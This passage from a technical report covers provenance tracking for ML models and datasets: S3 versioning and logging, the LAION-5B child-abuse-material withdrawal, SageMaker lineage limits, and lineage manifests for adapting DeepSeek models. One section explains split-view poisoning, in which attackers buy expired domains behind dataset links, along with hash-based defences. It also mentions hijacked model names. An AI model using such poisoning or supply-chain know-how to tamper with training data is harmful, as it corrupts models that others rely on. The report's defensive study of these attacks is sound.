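If S3 versioning is off, uploading new weights under an existing key overwrites the old ones, so investigators can't examine them after an incident. Versioning keeps the old object and its version ID. An ordinary deletion then hides the object behind a delete marker, but someone with sufficient permission can still permanently delete a specific version.

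Object Lock can prevent that. It works only with versioning and is also off by default. The team sets a retention period, during which S3 blocks deletion of the locked version. Users with a special permission can override the lock in governance mode, but nobody can in compliance mode, including the account's root user.

The lock applies to only one version, so someone can still upload a new version under the same key. A program that requests the key without a version ID will then get the new version. The provenance record and any training job that reads the weights should therefore specify the version ID as well as the key. The lock preserves whatever the team uploaded, including a wrong or corrupted file, so the team should check the digest before locking it. The manifest is worth locking too.

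### What an access log can prove

CloudTrail is AWS's service for logging requests. By default, it records actions on buckets, such as creating one or changing its access policy, and keeps these records for 90 days. Reading or writing an object is a data event, and AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* states that CloudTrail does not log these by default. Logging them costs extra because there can be so many. Data events never appear in CloudTrail's Event history, so finding no reads of the weights there does not show that nobody read them. Turning on logging after an incident does not recover earlier requests.

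Once logging is on, the entry for a read records the object, the time and the principal (the user, role or service whose credentials were used for the request). The entry is strong evidence that somebody with those credentials read the object, but it does not show what happened to the data afterwards. For example, if the training job's role read the weights, the job may have fine-tuned them, or it may have loaded them and then stopped with an error.

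The log is also weak evidence of what someone changed. Suppose an engineer downloads the weights to a laptop, quantizes them and uploads the result under the same key. The log records a read and then a write by the same person. It would record the same sequence if the engineer had uploaded the original file unchanged. The digests would show that the two versions differ, but the team would still have to ask the engineer what they did to the file.

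### Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage

Amazon's main competitors, Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage, have similar gaps. Google Cloud Storage gives each object a generation number that changes with every overwrite, even if versioning is off. It stores a CRC-32C for every object, but no MD5 digest for objects that it assembled from parts. In Azure Blob Storage, the ETag changes with every write, even one that changes only the metadata, and is not derived from the contents. Azure has a field for an MD5 digest, but for a file that arrives in blocks it holds whatever the client sent, and Azure does not check it against the whole file. Neither service computes a SHA-256 on upload, so the team would have to save the hub's digest as custom metadata on both. Both offer versioning and retention locks, but they log individual reads only if the customer turns that logging on.

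### Copies in other regions, accounts and laptops

The provenance record loses detail each time someone copies the weights again. S3's own replication, which can maintain a second copy in another region, is the safest way to copy them. The replica keeps the original's version ID, so DuraCloud can compare the two. AWS also replicates annotations automatically if the team has given the replication role permission to read them.

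A copy that an engineer makes by hand gets a new version ID and may get a new ETag. The system metadata that AWS lists for an object doesn't identify the source object. The 14 GiB file is too large for S3 to copy in one operation, so the engineer's tools will use a multipart copy, which leaves out annotations unless the engineer asks for them. A provenance record stored only as an annotation would be missing from the copy, with no error.

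When a partner company copies the weights from the team's bucket to a bucket in its own account, AWS delivers the log entry for the read to both accounts if both have set up logging. Later requests to the partner's bucket appear only in the logs of the partner and whoever makes the requests. The team can show that the partner received the file, but it has to ask the partner which models were derived from it.

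When an engineer downloads the file to a laptop, the log entry for that read is the last S3 record of the copy. S3 does not record whether the engineer then renames the file, sends it to a colleague or loads it onto a server. The team can use the digest to identify a copy that somebody finds, but it cannot search for copies on machines and in accounts it does not control.

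## A dataset withdrawn after it had been copied: LAION-5B

The team can check its copied weights against the hub because the publisher uploaded one fixed set of files. Many large datasets have no fixed set of files. LAION-5B consists of more than 5.85 billion links to images on other people's websites, each with a caption. Its maker, the non-profit LAION, has never distributed the images, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download them from the original websites.

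In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this a distributed dataset and give storage costs, privacy and copyright as reasons for the design. The images in LAION-5B would take up several hundred terabytes. The maintainer looks at the image behind a link, then publishes the link and caption. A user who requests the link later gets whatever the website returns then.

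A digest of the LAION-5B index identifies the list of links exactly, but not the images. Two people who download the images on different days can start from identical index files and end up with different training data that they both call LAION-5B.

### How far two downloads can differ

Some of the links stop working. DataComp-1B, a later dataset with the same design, lists 1.39 billion images, but *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that 1.12 billion of the links were valid. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports downloading less than 90% of the DataComp images its experiments called for. The resulting models fell slightly short of the published performance.

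A changed image is harder to notice than a missing one. Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M, an earlier dataset of about 408 million images, in August 2022 and found that 183 million images had changed since its release in 2021. Nobody had saved the original files, so they had to compare numerical summaries of the images, and their threshold was strict enough to count small edits as changes.

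A web server can also return code 200, which means success, without returning the requested page. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) examines web pages cited as sources in an existing collection of questions and answers. By HTTP status codes alone, 11.8% of the links were dead. Counting error messages, substitute pages and parked domains that arrived with code 200 raised the share to 16.0%.

Some download tools hide the losses by replacing missing images. *Theia* (2026) describes a downloader for Incidents1M, another dataset that consists of links. It collects exactly 100,000 intact images, replacing any link that fails permanently with another from the remaining 1.7 million. Two runs could therefore collect different sets of 100,000 images, so a matching count is very weak evidence that two teams used the same data.

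### Buying the domains behind the links

An attacker can exploit the delay between indexing and download. When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can register it and control what every link to that domain returns, much as someone who registers an abandoned Hugging Face name controls the models under it. Carlini and colleagues named the domain attack split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same link.

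Researchers calculated in 2023 that $60 would buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or in COYO-700M, a similar dataset. To test whether so few images could affect a model, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image classifier on it. An attacker who buys the domains can't edit the captions, so the researchers picked images whose captions already suited the attack. The model misclassified the chosen image in 60% of the attacks.

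They also bought expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests, and answered each one with "not found". They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

Carlini and colleagues propose that the maintainer publish a SHA-256 digest of each image with its link. The download tool recomputes the digest and discards any image that does not match, but this means harmless edits fail the check too. They had the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, although the mismatches are much more likely to come from websites resizing or re-encoding their pictures than from an attack. A perceptual hash, which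 changes little when someone resizes an image, would keep more of them, but attackers can construct images that fool it.

Six datasets, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, adopted the remedy of publishing image digests. Carlini and colleagues also added a digest check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. The check is optional, so published digests don't show that a particular user compared them with the downloaded images. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no digests. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) report in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, does list an image hash for each pair.

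*Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids the problem by storing the images themselves, which is possible because they are in the public domain. Its maintainers replace any image they have to withdraw, so a user still needs to record which version of the dataset they had.

### The withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) presents the Stanford Internet Observatory's findings on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. Thiel compared images with databases of known abuse material, using cryptographic and perceptual hashes, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find new candidates. The study covered about 32 million of the dataset's entries. It found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. The researchers called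 the validated number "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

LAION (2023) announced on 19 December that it was temporarily taking its datasets down. It also asked everyone who used LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspect links, because LAION could not change copies on other people's machines. The Stanford Internet Observatory's own summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the data.

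On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned index called Re-LAION-5B. Without opening any suspect links, its staff compared hashes of LAION-5B's images with more than 16 million hashes of known abuse material from two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with a further list from Thiel. LAION had computed the image hashes in early 2023 as a defence against poisoning, in response to Carlini and colleagues' work. If those hashes had not existed, LAION would have had to download the images again, even though some are illegal to possess and others had disappeared.

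LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. Its announcement lists 1,714 matches from Thiel's hashes, 1,129 from the Canadian centre's and 18 from the Internet Watch Foundation's. These total 2,861, so the lists presumably overlap. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead, but the bound applies only to images that these lists could identify. An exact hash misses a resized copy of a known image, and no list includes images that nobody has reported.

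Re-LAION-5B has 5,526,641,167 pairs. LAION says its additional filters for unsafe content removed about 65 million entries from one version and 176 million from a stricter one. Subtracting even the larger number from the original 5.85 billion leaves about 5.67 billion, roughly 150 million more than the published total, and LAION does not explain the difference in its announcement. A record may therefore be missing from the new index for reasons other than safety filtering.

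### What the holder of an old copy could establish

LAION recommends that anyone with an old copy compare it with the new index and delete every entry missing from the new one. The comparison does not reveal which links led to suspected abuse material, because those 2,236 links are mixed in with tens of millions of other missing entries. The holder can therefore clean the copy without learning whether it contained any of the illegal images.

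The comparison requires the holder to have kept each image's link or hash. Links alone are not enough to find every copy of an image, since *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. The images in a copy of the dataset also depend on the year it was downloaded. The Stanford report concluded that a copy downloaded in late 2023 would contain thousands of illegal images.

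Deleting the images can destroy the evidence of what a model trained on. LAION said that European data protection law required it to delete the abuse material immediately, so it could not keep the material for a later investigation. A holder of the dataset could instead keep SHA-256 digests of the images. At 32 bytes each, digests for 5.85 billion images take up about 187 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the space the images need.

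An image can also reach a model through another dataset. Hong and colleagues report that CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, because both take their links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A developer who used only CommonPool might reasonably ignore a warning about LAION-5B.

### What happened to the models

Hong and colleagues report that the developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen have disclosed training on subsets of LAION-5B. Someone who has only a model's weights cannot list the images it was trained on. Researchers have prompted Stable Diffusion and Imagen with captions from the training data and obtained near-copies of the original images. A near-copy is good evidence that the model trained on that image, but a failed attempt to obtain one is not evidence that it didn't.

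In 2024, the AI company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face after the Stanford report called for such models to be deprecated, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Removing a repository does not delete copies that people have already downloaded or models they have fine-tuned from them.

Newer models can be harder to trace. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that Stability AI named LAION as a source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but that the model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". A company that deploys this model cannot tell from the card whether a recall of LAION-5B affects it.

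### Missing and incorrect documentation

Most publishers on Hugging Face disclose even less. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.9 million models there and found that 29.6% named a base model in their metadata and only 7.1% named a training dataset. Someone who searched that metadata for descendants of a withdrawn dataset would probably miss most of them. Of the 3,338 datasets in the same audit, 34.7% had no README file.

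A dataset's name may not show which version someone used. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) surveyed dataset documentation and found no information about how older versions are managed. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a sample of 10,000 pairs from LAION-5B, then explains that they came from a filtered Re-LAION subset because the original was no longer available. The researchers also kept only images whose links still worked. They disclosed all this, but a record that copied only the name "LAION-5B" would be wrong.

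Documentation can also be inaccurate. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) identifies two datasets whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written the text, although their own methodology sections contradicted this. LAION-5B came with a score for how likely each image was to have a watermark. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) checked 1,308 images by hand. At the usual threshold, only 34% of the images the score flagged had a watermark, and it missed almost half of those that did. A team that filtered on this score could document the filter perfectly and still be wrong about whether the remaining images had watermarks.

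The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, reconstructs missing dataset histories by hand. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from their original sources to the packaged collections that developers download, with legal and AI experts guiding the annotation. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) extended the work to nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than 33% had restrictive licenses, but over 80% of the source content carried non-commercial restrictions, so a developer who reads only the final dataset's license would often miss a restriction on its sources. These audits trace whole datasets, whereas a recall may concern a single record.

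### Following one record into training

Suppose the team's dataset of sample conversations has six records. Records 2 and 5 contain the same text, and record 4 is too short to be useful. The team prepares the data in four steps, and each step produces a new file with a new digest.

| Step | Records in the file | What the team should save |
|---|---|---|
| Download | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Revision, file digest, and an ID and digest for each record |
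| Filter | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | Filter rule and version, IDs of the removed records |
| Deduplicate | 1, 2, 3, 6 | Matching rule, and the fact that record 2 now stands for record 5 |
| Shuffle | 6, 2, 1, 3 | The new order |
| Tokenize | 6, 2, 1, 3, as numbers | Tokenizer digest and settings, where each record starts and ends |

Data versioning tools can store the five file digests, but the digests show only that the files differ. If the publisher withdraws record 4, the team needs the filter's list to show that the record was never used in training.

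Record 5 is harder to trace. Its ID is absent from the final file, so a simple search would suggest that the model was never trained on it, but the model was trained on the same text as record 2. The team can discover this only if it saved the link between the two records when it removed the duplicate. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) kept such links at a much larger scale in *RefinedGAW*. They reduced 786 million texts from German academic websites to 111 million unique ones and kept information about the web addresses and dates at which each text had appeared.

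Tokenizing can remove the boundaries between records, because training software often joins many texts and cuts the result into blocks of equal length. It may also cut off the end of a long conversation, so that only part of the record reaches the model. The saved start and end positions would show this.

Repeating the steps later instead of saving all this can work for a simple filter, but it can fail badly for data from the web. In August 2026, Idahl and colleagues tried to rebuild samples of their dataset from its links. They could still download 36% of the web pages, and only 5% of the pages yielded exactly the archived text. PDFs had a further problem, because the software that reads text from page images does not always give the same output. Even when a PDF was byte-for-byte identical to the archived one, the extracted text matched only 36% of the time.

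Record 3 is in the final file, but that does not prove the model trained on it. The shuffle put it last, so a job that stopped after three records would never have reached it. To find out, the team needs a log from the training job of which file it opened and how far it read.

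## What Amazon SageMaker records about a training job

The team in the example runs its fine-tuning as a SageMaker training job, on machines that AWS starts for the job and then shuts down. SageMaker's lineage record lists the S3 locations the team gave the job and links them to the resulting model and to any endpoint that serves it. The record does not show how far the job read into a file.

According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker ML Lineage Tracking*, customers can query this record to find the exact artifacts behind a model, and can then reproduce the model if they have access to "the exact dataset that was used". This condition is hard to meet because SageMaker records the dataset's location but does not keep a copy. Even with the right dataset, a rerun would usually produce different weights.

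### The lineage graph

SageMaker stores lineage as a graph, which is a set of nodes with links between them. AWS's *Lineage Tracking Entities* defines the main types of node:

- An artifact is an object or a set of data with an address, such as a dataset in S3 or a container image (the packaged software in which a job runs).
- An action is an activity, such as deploying a model.
- A context groups other nodes. Each endpoint has one.
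- A trial component represents a job.

The links are called associations, and each has a direction. AWS suggests labelling the link from a dataset to a training job "ContributedTo" and the link from the job to its model "Produced", but it doesn't restrict how customers use these labels.

SageMaker defines artifacts more loosely than SLSA does. An artifact node in SageMaker represents whatever is at an address, so the files there can change without the node changing.

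SageMaker creates most of the graph automatically. The table lists the nodes it creates, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI–Created Tracking Entities*.

| What the team does | Nodes that SageMaker creates |
|---|---|
| Runs a training job | The job, its container image, each input location, the output location and any checkpoint location |
| Runs a processing job, for example to clean data | The job, its container image, and each input and output location |
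| Runs a model over a stored dataset | The job, the input location and the location of the results |
| Registers a model package | The package, its group, the creation of this version, the model and its container images |
| Deploys an endpoint | The endpoint, the deployment, the model, its package and its container images |

A team can also chain its jobs into a pipeline that SageMaker runs. Each job still gets the nodes listed above, and the team can query the graph to find which pipeline run started a particular training job.

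### Tracing an endpoint back to its inputs

Suppose the team's endpoint serves version 3 of a registered model, and the team wants to know what went into that version. The team starts a query at the endpoint and asks for "ascendants", the nodes from which the endpoint descends. The query goes back through the deployment to the model package and model file, then to the training job and its inputs. AWS's *Querying Lineage Entities* includes sample code for this kind of query.

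| Node | What the team can read there | What it must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | The endpoint's identifier and the deployment that created it | Which bytes the server has loaded |
| Model package | Group, version and approval status | Why somebody approved it |
| Model file | S3 location of the file | SHA-256 digest of the weights |
| Training job | Name, settings, container image | Which files the script opened |
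| Inputs | S3 location of each input | Digests, hub repository and commit |

The trace stops at the S3 locations of the inputs. The tutorial in AWS's *Manually Create Tracking Entities* traces an endpoint this way, and its last step prints the S3 address of a folder of training data. To continue the trace to Hugging Face, the team needs the repository name and commit that it saved when it made its copy.

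By default, SageMaker packs a training job's output into a compressed archive called model.tar.gz, which the team has to unpack before checking the digest of the weights.

The record may identify the container image better than any other input. AWS's *Data and artifacts lineage tracking* explains that the address of an image in Amazon's container registry can include the image's digest. If the team requested the image by digest, the node identifies its exact contents. The team can also request an image by a tag such as "latest", which someone may later move to another image.

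A lineage query can follow at most ten links. The trace above uses about four, and each earlier job adds two more (one from its input and one to its output), so a single query covers roughly four successive jobs. To trace a longer history, the team has to start another query from the last node. AWS doesn't offer lineage queries in six of its Regions, including Milan, Spain and Tel Aviv.

The direction of the query also matters, because a search for ascendants and descendants at once follows links both ways from every node it visits. In AWS's example, a training job is run twice and both models are deployed. Searching in both directions from one model returns both endpoints, because they trace back to the same container image. A team that used this search for a recall could get a long list of endpoints whose models never used the bad dataset.

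### When the files at a location change

SageMaker takes an input's address from the request that starts the job. According to AWS's documentation, SageMaker does not track S3 inputs by the key and hash or ETag of each file. SageMaker reuses nodes, so there can be only one artifact node for each address.

Suppose the team trains model A in March on the files in a folder called conversations/. In April an engineer uploads a corrected dataset to the same folder under the same filenames, and in May the team trains model B on that folder. The graph links both models to a single node. If the March dataset turns out to contain illegal material, a forward query from that node returns the endpoints of both models, although the team never trained model B on the March dataset.

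The opposite error, missing a model, is worse because the team might leave that model running. If another engineer had copied the March files to conversations-backup/ and trained model C on the copy, SageMaker would have created a separate node for the new address, and a forward query from conversations/ would miss model C.

S3 versioning only partly solves this, because AWS's *S3DataSource*, which lists the settings for a training input, has no field for a version ID or a digest. The team can give SageMaker a manifest of the objects to use, but the manifest lists only their keys. If versioning was on, the team can compare the job's start time with the upload times of the stored versions to work out which one the job probably read. If versioning was off, the March files no longer exist in that folder.

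More commonly, the team gives SageMaker a key prefix, and the job receives every object whose key starts with it. Any file someone adds to the folder becomes part of the next job's input. A prefix without a final slash can also match unintended folders, as when "conversations" matches conversations-backup/.

An artifact node can hold better identifiers. AWS's *ArtifactSourceType* lists four types: an MD5 hash, an S3 ETag, an S3 version and "Custom". A SHA-256 digest would have to go under "Custom". These identifiers are optional, and they can become misleading because SageMaker reuses the node. If the team attached the March digest to conversations/ and nobody updated it, model B would appear to descend from the March files.

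It is simpler to put every version of a dataset in a new folder, with the commit ID or digest in the folder's name, and block later writes to it. Each version then gets its own node, and the address in the graph leads to one fixed set of files. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Tracking and managing assets used in AI development with Amazon SageMaker AI* describes a newer SageMaker feature for registering datasets and numbering their versions. The customer supplies the S3 location and description for each dataset, so giving every version its own folder would still be wise.

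### Base models that the script downloads itself

The team's training script can fetch files that are not among the job's inputs. Hugging Face's *Run training on Amazon SageMaker* shows a typical case, in which the job runs `train.py` with the setting `--model_name_or_path distilbert-base-uncased`. DistilBERT is a small language model, and a script that loads it by this name downloads it from the hub during the job.

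The base model then has no node in the graph. A backward query from the endpoint finds the dataset and the container image, and the result looks complete. A forward query for everything derived from DistilBERT can't be run, because it has no starting node.

SageMaker saves the script's settings with the training job, so an investigator who opens the job can read the model name "distilbert-base-uncased". However, the name does not identify a revision, and it would look the same if an attacker had taken it over. If the name is written inside the script instead of passed as a setting, it won't appear in the job's settings.

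Pinning the commit would keep the base model's version from changing, but the model would still be missing from the graph. To get a node for it, the team should give the job the checked S3 copy of the model as an input.

SageMaker can enforce this with network isolation, an optional setting that blocks the training container's network connections. SageMaker still delivers the declared S3 inputs, but a script that tries to reach Hugging Face fails. This is close to the sandbox that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe, and it is the strongest protection SageMaker offers against undeclared inputs. It also breaks any script that installs packages from the internet when it starts, so a team using it for the first time should expect to fix some scripts.

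Deployments can bypass S3 too. On HyperPod, SageMaker's service for running large clusters, a customer can name Hugging Face as the source of a model. AWS's *Hugging Face Hub model deployment failures* explains that the server downloads such a model from the hub during deployment. There may be no S3 copy to examine later.

### Work done outside SageMaker

Suppose an engineer downloads the fine-tuned weights to a laptop, quantizes them, uploads the result to a new folder in S3 and deploys it. SageMaker creates nodes for the endpoint and the model file, but it has no job to link to the file. A backward query ends at the file without an error. The team can't tell from the graph whether the file came from a laptop, another company or an attacker.

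The engineer can fill the gap by hand, because AWS lets customers create their own nodes and links. The engineer could add an action for the quantization and link it to both files. The engineer could also extend the graph to the hub by adding a node for the Hugging Face repository, with the commit ID in its address, and a "DerivedFrom" link to the S3 copy, but SageMaker does not check whether either addition is accurate.

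SageMaker limits these manual entries to 6,000 artifacts, 6,000 associations, 3,000 actions and 500 contexts. These limits are high enough for most companies to record the source of every model, but far too low to trace individual dataset records, because each record would need its own node.

AWS has a separate lineage feature in SageMaker Unified Studio, a workspace for data and AI projects. It accepts events in OpenLineage, an open format that many data-processing tools can produce, so it can cover some work outside AWS. In July 2026, AWS extended the feature to another type of Unified Studio account setup. Ishikawa (2026), in *[Update] I tried out Data Lineage supported by Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio*, posted lineage events there, viewed the resulting graph and then deleted the events. Many teams instead track work outside AWS with tools such as DVC or MLflow.

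### Copies in other accounts

Companies often use one AWS account for training and another for production. Each account has its own lineage graph, and AWS's *Tracking Cross-Account Lineage* explains how to connect them. The owner of one account shares its lineage with the other account, which must accept. After that, when SageMaker creates a node for data that already has a node in the shared graph, it links the two nodes with the label "SameAs", so a query can follow the lineage from one account to the other.

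This works well when both accounts read from the same bucket. It probably fails when the second account uses its own copy of the data, because the copy has a different address and SageMaker doesn't compare digests. Someone would have to add the link by hand. AWS also requires a job's input bucket to be in the same Region as the job, so a team that trains in several Regions needs a copy in each.

An account that shares its lineage must share all of it, so a company that wants to show a customer the history of one model would have to reveal the history of every other model in the account. The sharing policy must also let the other account add and delete associations, which may be acceptable between two departments but is a strange permission to give an outside auditor.

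### Deleting lineage

Users can delete nodes and links. The sample code in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Lineage* builds a small graph and then removes it, deleting each node's links before the node itself. Queries run after a deletion return only the remaining nodes and links, and don't indicate that any were deleted.

An investigator can also check the training job's description in SageMaker, which lists the input locations separately from the lineage graph. By default, CloudTrail records requests to delete nodes or links in the graph, but it keeps these records for only 90 days unless the team has arranged to keep them longer.

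AWS's guides to lineage tracking don't state how long SageMaker keeps the graph. A team that needs to answer questions about a model several years later should export the lineage when it deploys the model and store the export with the model's manifest.

### Versions and approvals

The team registers its finished model in SageMaker's Model Registry, a catalogue that groups the versions of each model and numbers them in order. Since November 2024, the registry has also displayed a registered model's lineage, including its datasets, training jobs and endpoints (AWS, *SageMaker Model Registry now supports model lineage to improve model governance*, 2024).

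A model version can have the status PendingManualApproval, Approved or Rejected. According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, approving a version can automatically start its deployment. The request that changes the status needs only the version's identifier and the new status. It can come from a person who has read a full evaluation or from a script that approves every model whose accuracy exceeds some threshold.

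An approval is therefore a decision to use the model, not evidence of where it came from. If the team's script downloaded a base model from a hijacked name, and the attacker's weights performed well on the team's tests, the version would get the status Approved. It would get the same status if someone had uploaded the weights from a laptop.

The approval record still helps with accountability. AWS's *ModelPackage* has fields for the user who last modified a version and the time of the change. These fields hold only the latest change, so if somebody has edited a version since its approval, the team needs CloudTrail to find out who approved it.

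Approval states can also speed up a recall. In AWS's project templates, changing a version from Approved to Rejected automatically deploys the latest version that is still approved. If version 3 used a bad dataset, the replacement will probably be version 2, which may have used the same dataset, so the team should check version 2's lineage before rejecting version 3.

### Google's and Microsoft's equivalents

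Google's Vertex ML Metadata and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning keep similar records. Vertex stores artifacts, executions and contexts as nodes. Azure Machine Learning organises its record around jobs and registered "assets", which include datasets and models.

| | SageMaker | Vertex ML Metadata | Azure Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic record | Jobs, model packages and endpoints | Mainly the steps of Vertex AI pipelines | Jobs with their declared inputs and outputs |
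| Identifies an input by | S3 location | Address, plus any details the team adds | Location, or the name and version of a data asset |
| Base model that a script downloads | No node | No node unless the script logs one | Not listed as an input |
| Work outside the service | Manual entries | Manual entries | Manual registration |
| Use across accounts | All lineage or none | A separate store for each project and Region | Shared registries for models and other assets |
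| Deletion | Users can delete nodes and links | Users can delete nodes | Users can archive data assets but not delete them |
| Approval of a model version | Three built-in states | No built-in state, but versions can have labels | No built-in state, but versions can have tags |

Azure Machine Learning has two advantages for this kind of tracing. First, it saves a snapshot of the folder that contains the training script, and records the commit if the folder is a Git repository, so an investigator can later read the script and see which model it requested from the hub. Second, it doesn't let users delete data assets, which prevents gaps in a job's history. However, a data asset normally points to files in the customer's own storage, where somebody can still change or delete them.

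None of the three services routinely saves a SHA-256 digest of each input file that the team could compare with the one on Hugging Face.

### Who can change these records

Anyone with the right permissions in the team's AWS account can add, edit or delete lineage. An engineer could link a model to a properly licensed dataset that it never used, or remove the link to one that the team should not have used. *QueryLineage* returns each node's identifier and type, but does not show whether SageMaker created the node or a person added it. The team has to request further details one node at a time.

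This is often good enough for the team's own purposes. Engineers who want to know what they deployed last month have little reason to falsify the records, and SageMaker's automatic entries are more reliable than memory.

A customer or regulator has a harder time checking the record. The team can give them an export or access to the account's whole graph, but the nodes and links aren't signed, so an outsider can't tell whether anyone has edited them. Without signatures, the record seems closer to SLSA level 1 than to level 2.

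CloudTrail can provide somewhat better evidence because it can optionally sign summaries of its log files, which makes later changes detectable. A saved log of the request that started the training job would be difficult for the team to forge, and it would give an outsider good reason to believe that the job was told to read conversations/. The outsider would still have to ask the team what was in that folder when the job ran.

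## Lineage files a team writes itself: post-training DeepSeek-V4

SageMaker can build a lineage graph automatically because AWS runs the training job. A team that trains outside such a service has to write its own records. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in China describes one way to do this in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on adapting two DeepSeek language models. The larger, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters.

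The institute trained the models in two rounds to solve operations research problems, such as planning staff schedules or deliveries. Continued pre-training (CPT) used a large mixture of documents, mostly about optimization, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used about 10,000 example problems with answers. On a benchmark that compares the structure of a model's answer with a reference solution, the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 48.73% after SFT alone and 59.39% after both rounds. The institute can attribute the gain to CPT only if it knows which checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) each SFT run started from.

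### What each stage writes

Appendix D of the report describes manifests that link five stages. Each stage writes its manifest as soon as it finishes, recording the actual file paths and important environment settings so that nobody has to reconstruct them later.

| Stage | What the manifest records | Folder that holds it |
|---|---|---|
| CPT | Configuration and lineage of the run | The run's output |
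| SFT | The same, with a link to the CPT run | The run's output |
| Conversion to Hugging Face format | Artifact ID, training run, checkpoint folder and iteration, output folder, CPT lineage | The converted weights |
| Deployment | Deployment ID, artifact, training run, path to the weights, served name, endpoint address | The server's logs |
| Evaluation | References to the deployment, artifact, SFT run and CPT run, alongside the scores | The benchmark results |

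If the training checkpoint still exists, engineers can check its link to the converted weights by repeating the conversion and comparing digests.

Every stage also copies its manifest to a central registry, a set of JSON files. The copy beside the weights goes with them when someone copies the whole folder to another machine, and engineers can still read it if the registry is unavailable. The registry's copy lets the institute see all its runs on one dashboard. Comparing the two copies could also reveal a careless edit to one of them, but Appendix D describes no such comparison.

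The chain starts at CPT and has no stage for downloading DeepSeek's original weights. The CPT run's saved configuration presumably includes the path to those weights, but a path on the institute's cluster does not identify a commit on the hub. The team would need another manifest to record the download's repository name, commit ID and digests.

### Endpoint names and model versions

The institute uses the served model name, IP address and port to reach a model, and the manifest in the weights folder to identify it. Engineers can then replace the model behind an endpoint without changing the name that other software uses. If an endpoint called "planner" served one version on Monday and a newer one on Tuesday, scores filed under "planner" would mix the two, but the deployment manifests would still distinguish them.

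This works only if the evaluation software receives the right deployment manifest, which engineers supply through an optional environment variable. If they leave it unset, the evaluation still runs, but nobody can automatically trace the scores to particular weights. Leaving in a manifest from an earlier deployment would be worse, because the scores would then have a complete chain to the wrong model. Appendix D does not describe a check for outdated manifests.

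*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes a check that compares an expected manifest with one observed from the running system. Both contain a SHA-256 hash for each component, including the model, tokenizer and system prompt, and a single mismatch fails the check. This would catch Tuesday's mistake if the model's hash came from the weights the server had actually loaded.

### The four confidence levels

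The institute labels each link in the chain with one of four confidence levels.

- `exact_manifest`: The later stage read a manifest that the earlier stage wrote. For example, the script that launches a server reads the manifest in the weights folder.
- `path_match`: Two separately written records contain the same path. For example, an SFT run loads its starting weights from the folder where a CPT run saved its checkpoints.
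- `inferred_from_log`: The institute has reserved this level for future use. It might apply if a training log named the checkpoint that the software loaded.
- `missing`: The system has too little information to make the link. This would happen if an engineer moved a CPT checkpoint to a new folder before starting SFT, even though the link is real.

The levels describe how the system found a link, not how likely the files are to be the right ones. For example, a deployment can have an `exact_manifest` link to weights that somebody has since replaced.

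### When a checkpoint changes but its path does not

Suppose CPT run A saves its checkpoint to `cpt-output/` in May, and an SFT run loads it in June. In July an engineer starts CPT run B with different data and forgets to change the output folder, so run B overwrites run A's checkpoint. The paths in the SFT and CPT records still match, and the link is still labeled `path_match`. Anyone who follows the link will find run B's weights, which the SFT run never used.

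If run B had overwritten the checkpoint before June, the SFT run would have started from run B's weights. Both CPT runs would have the same save path, so someone comparing paths could link the SFT run to run A and attribute the SFT run's score to the wrong data.

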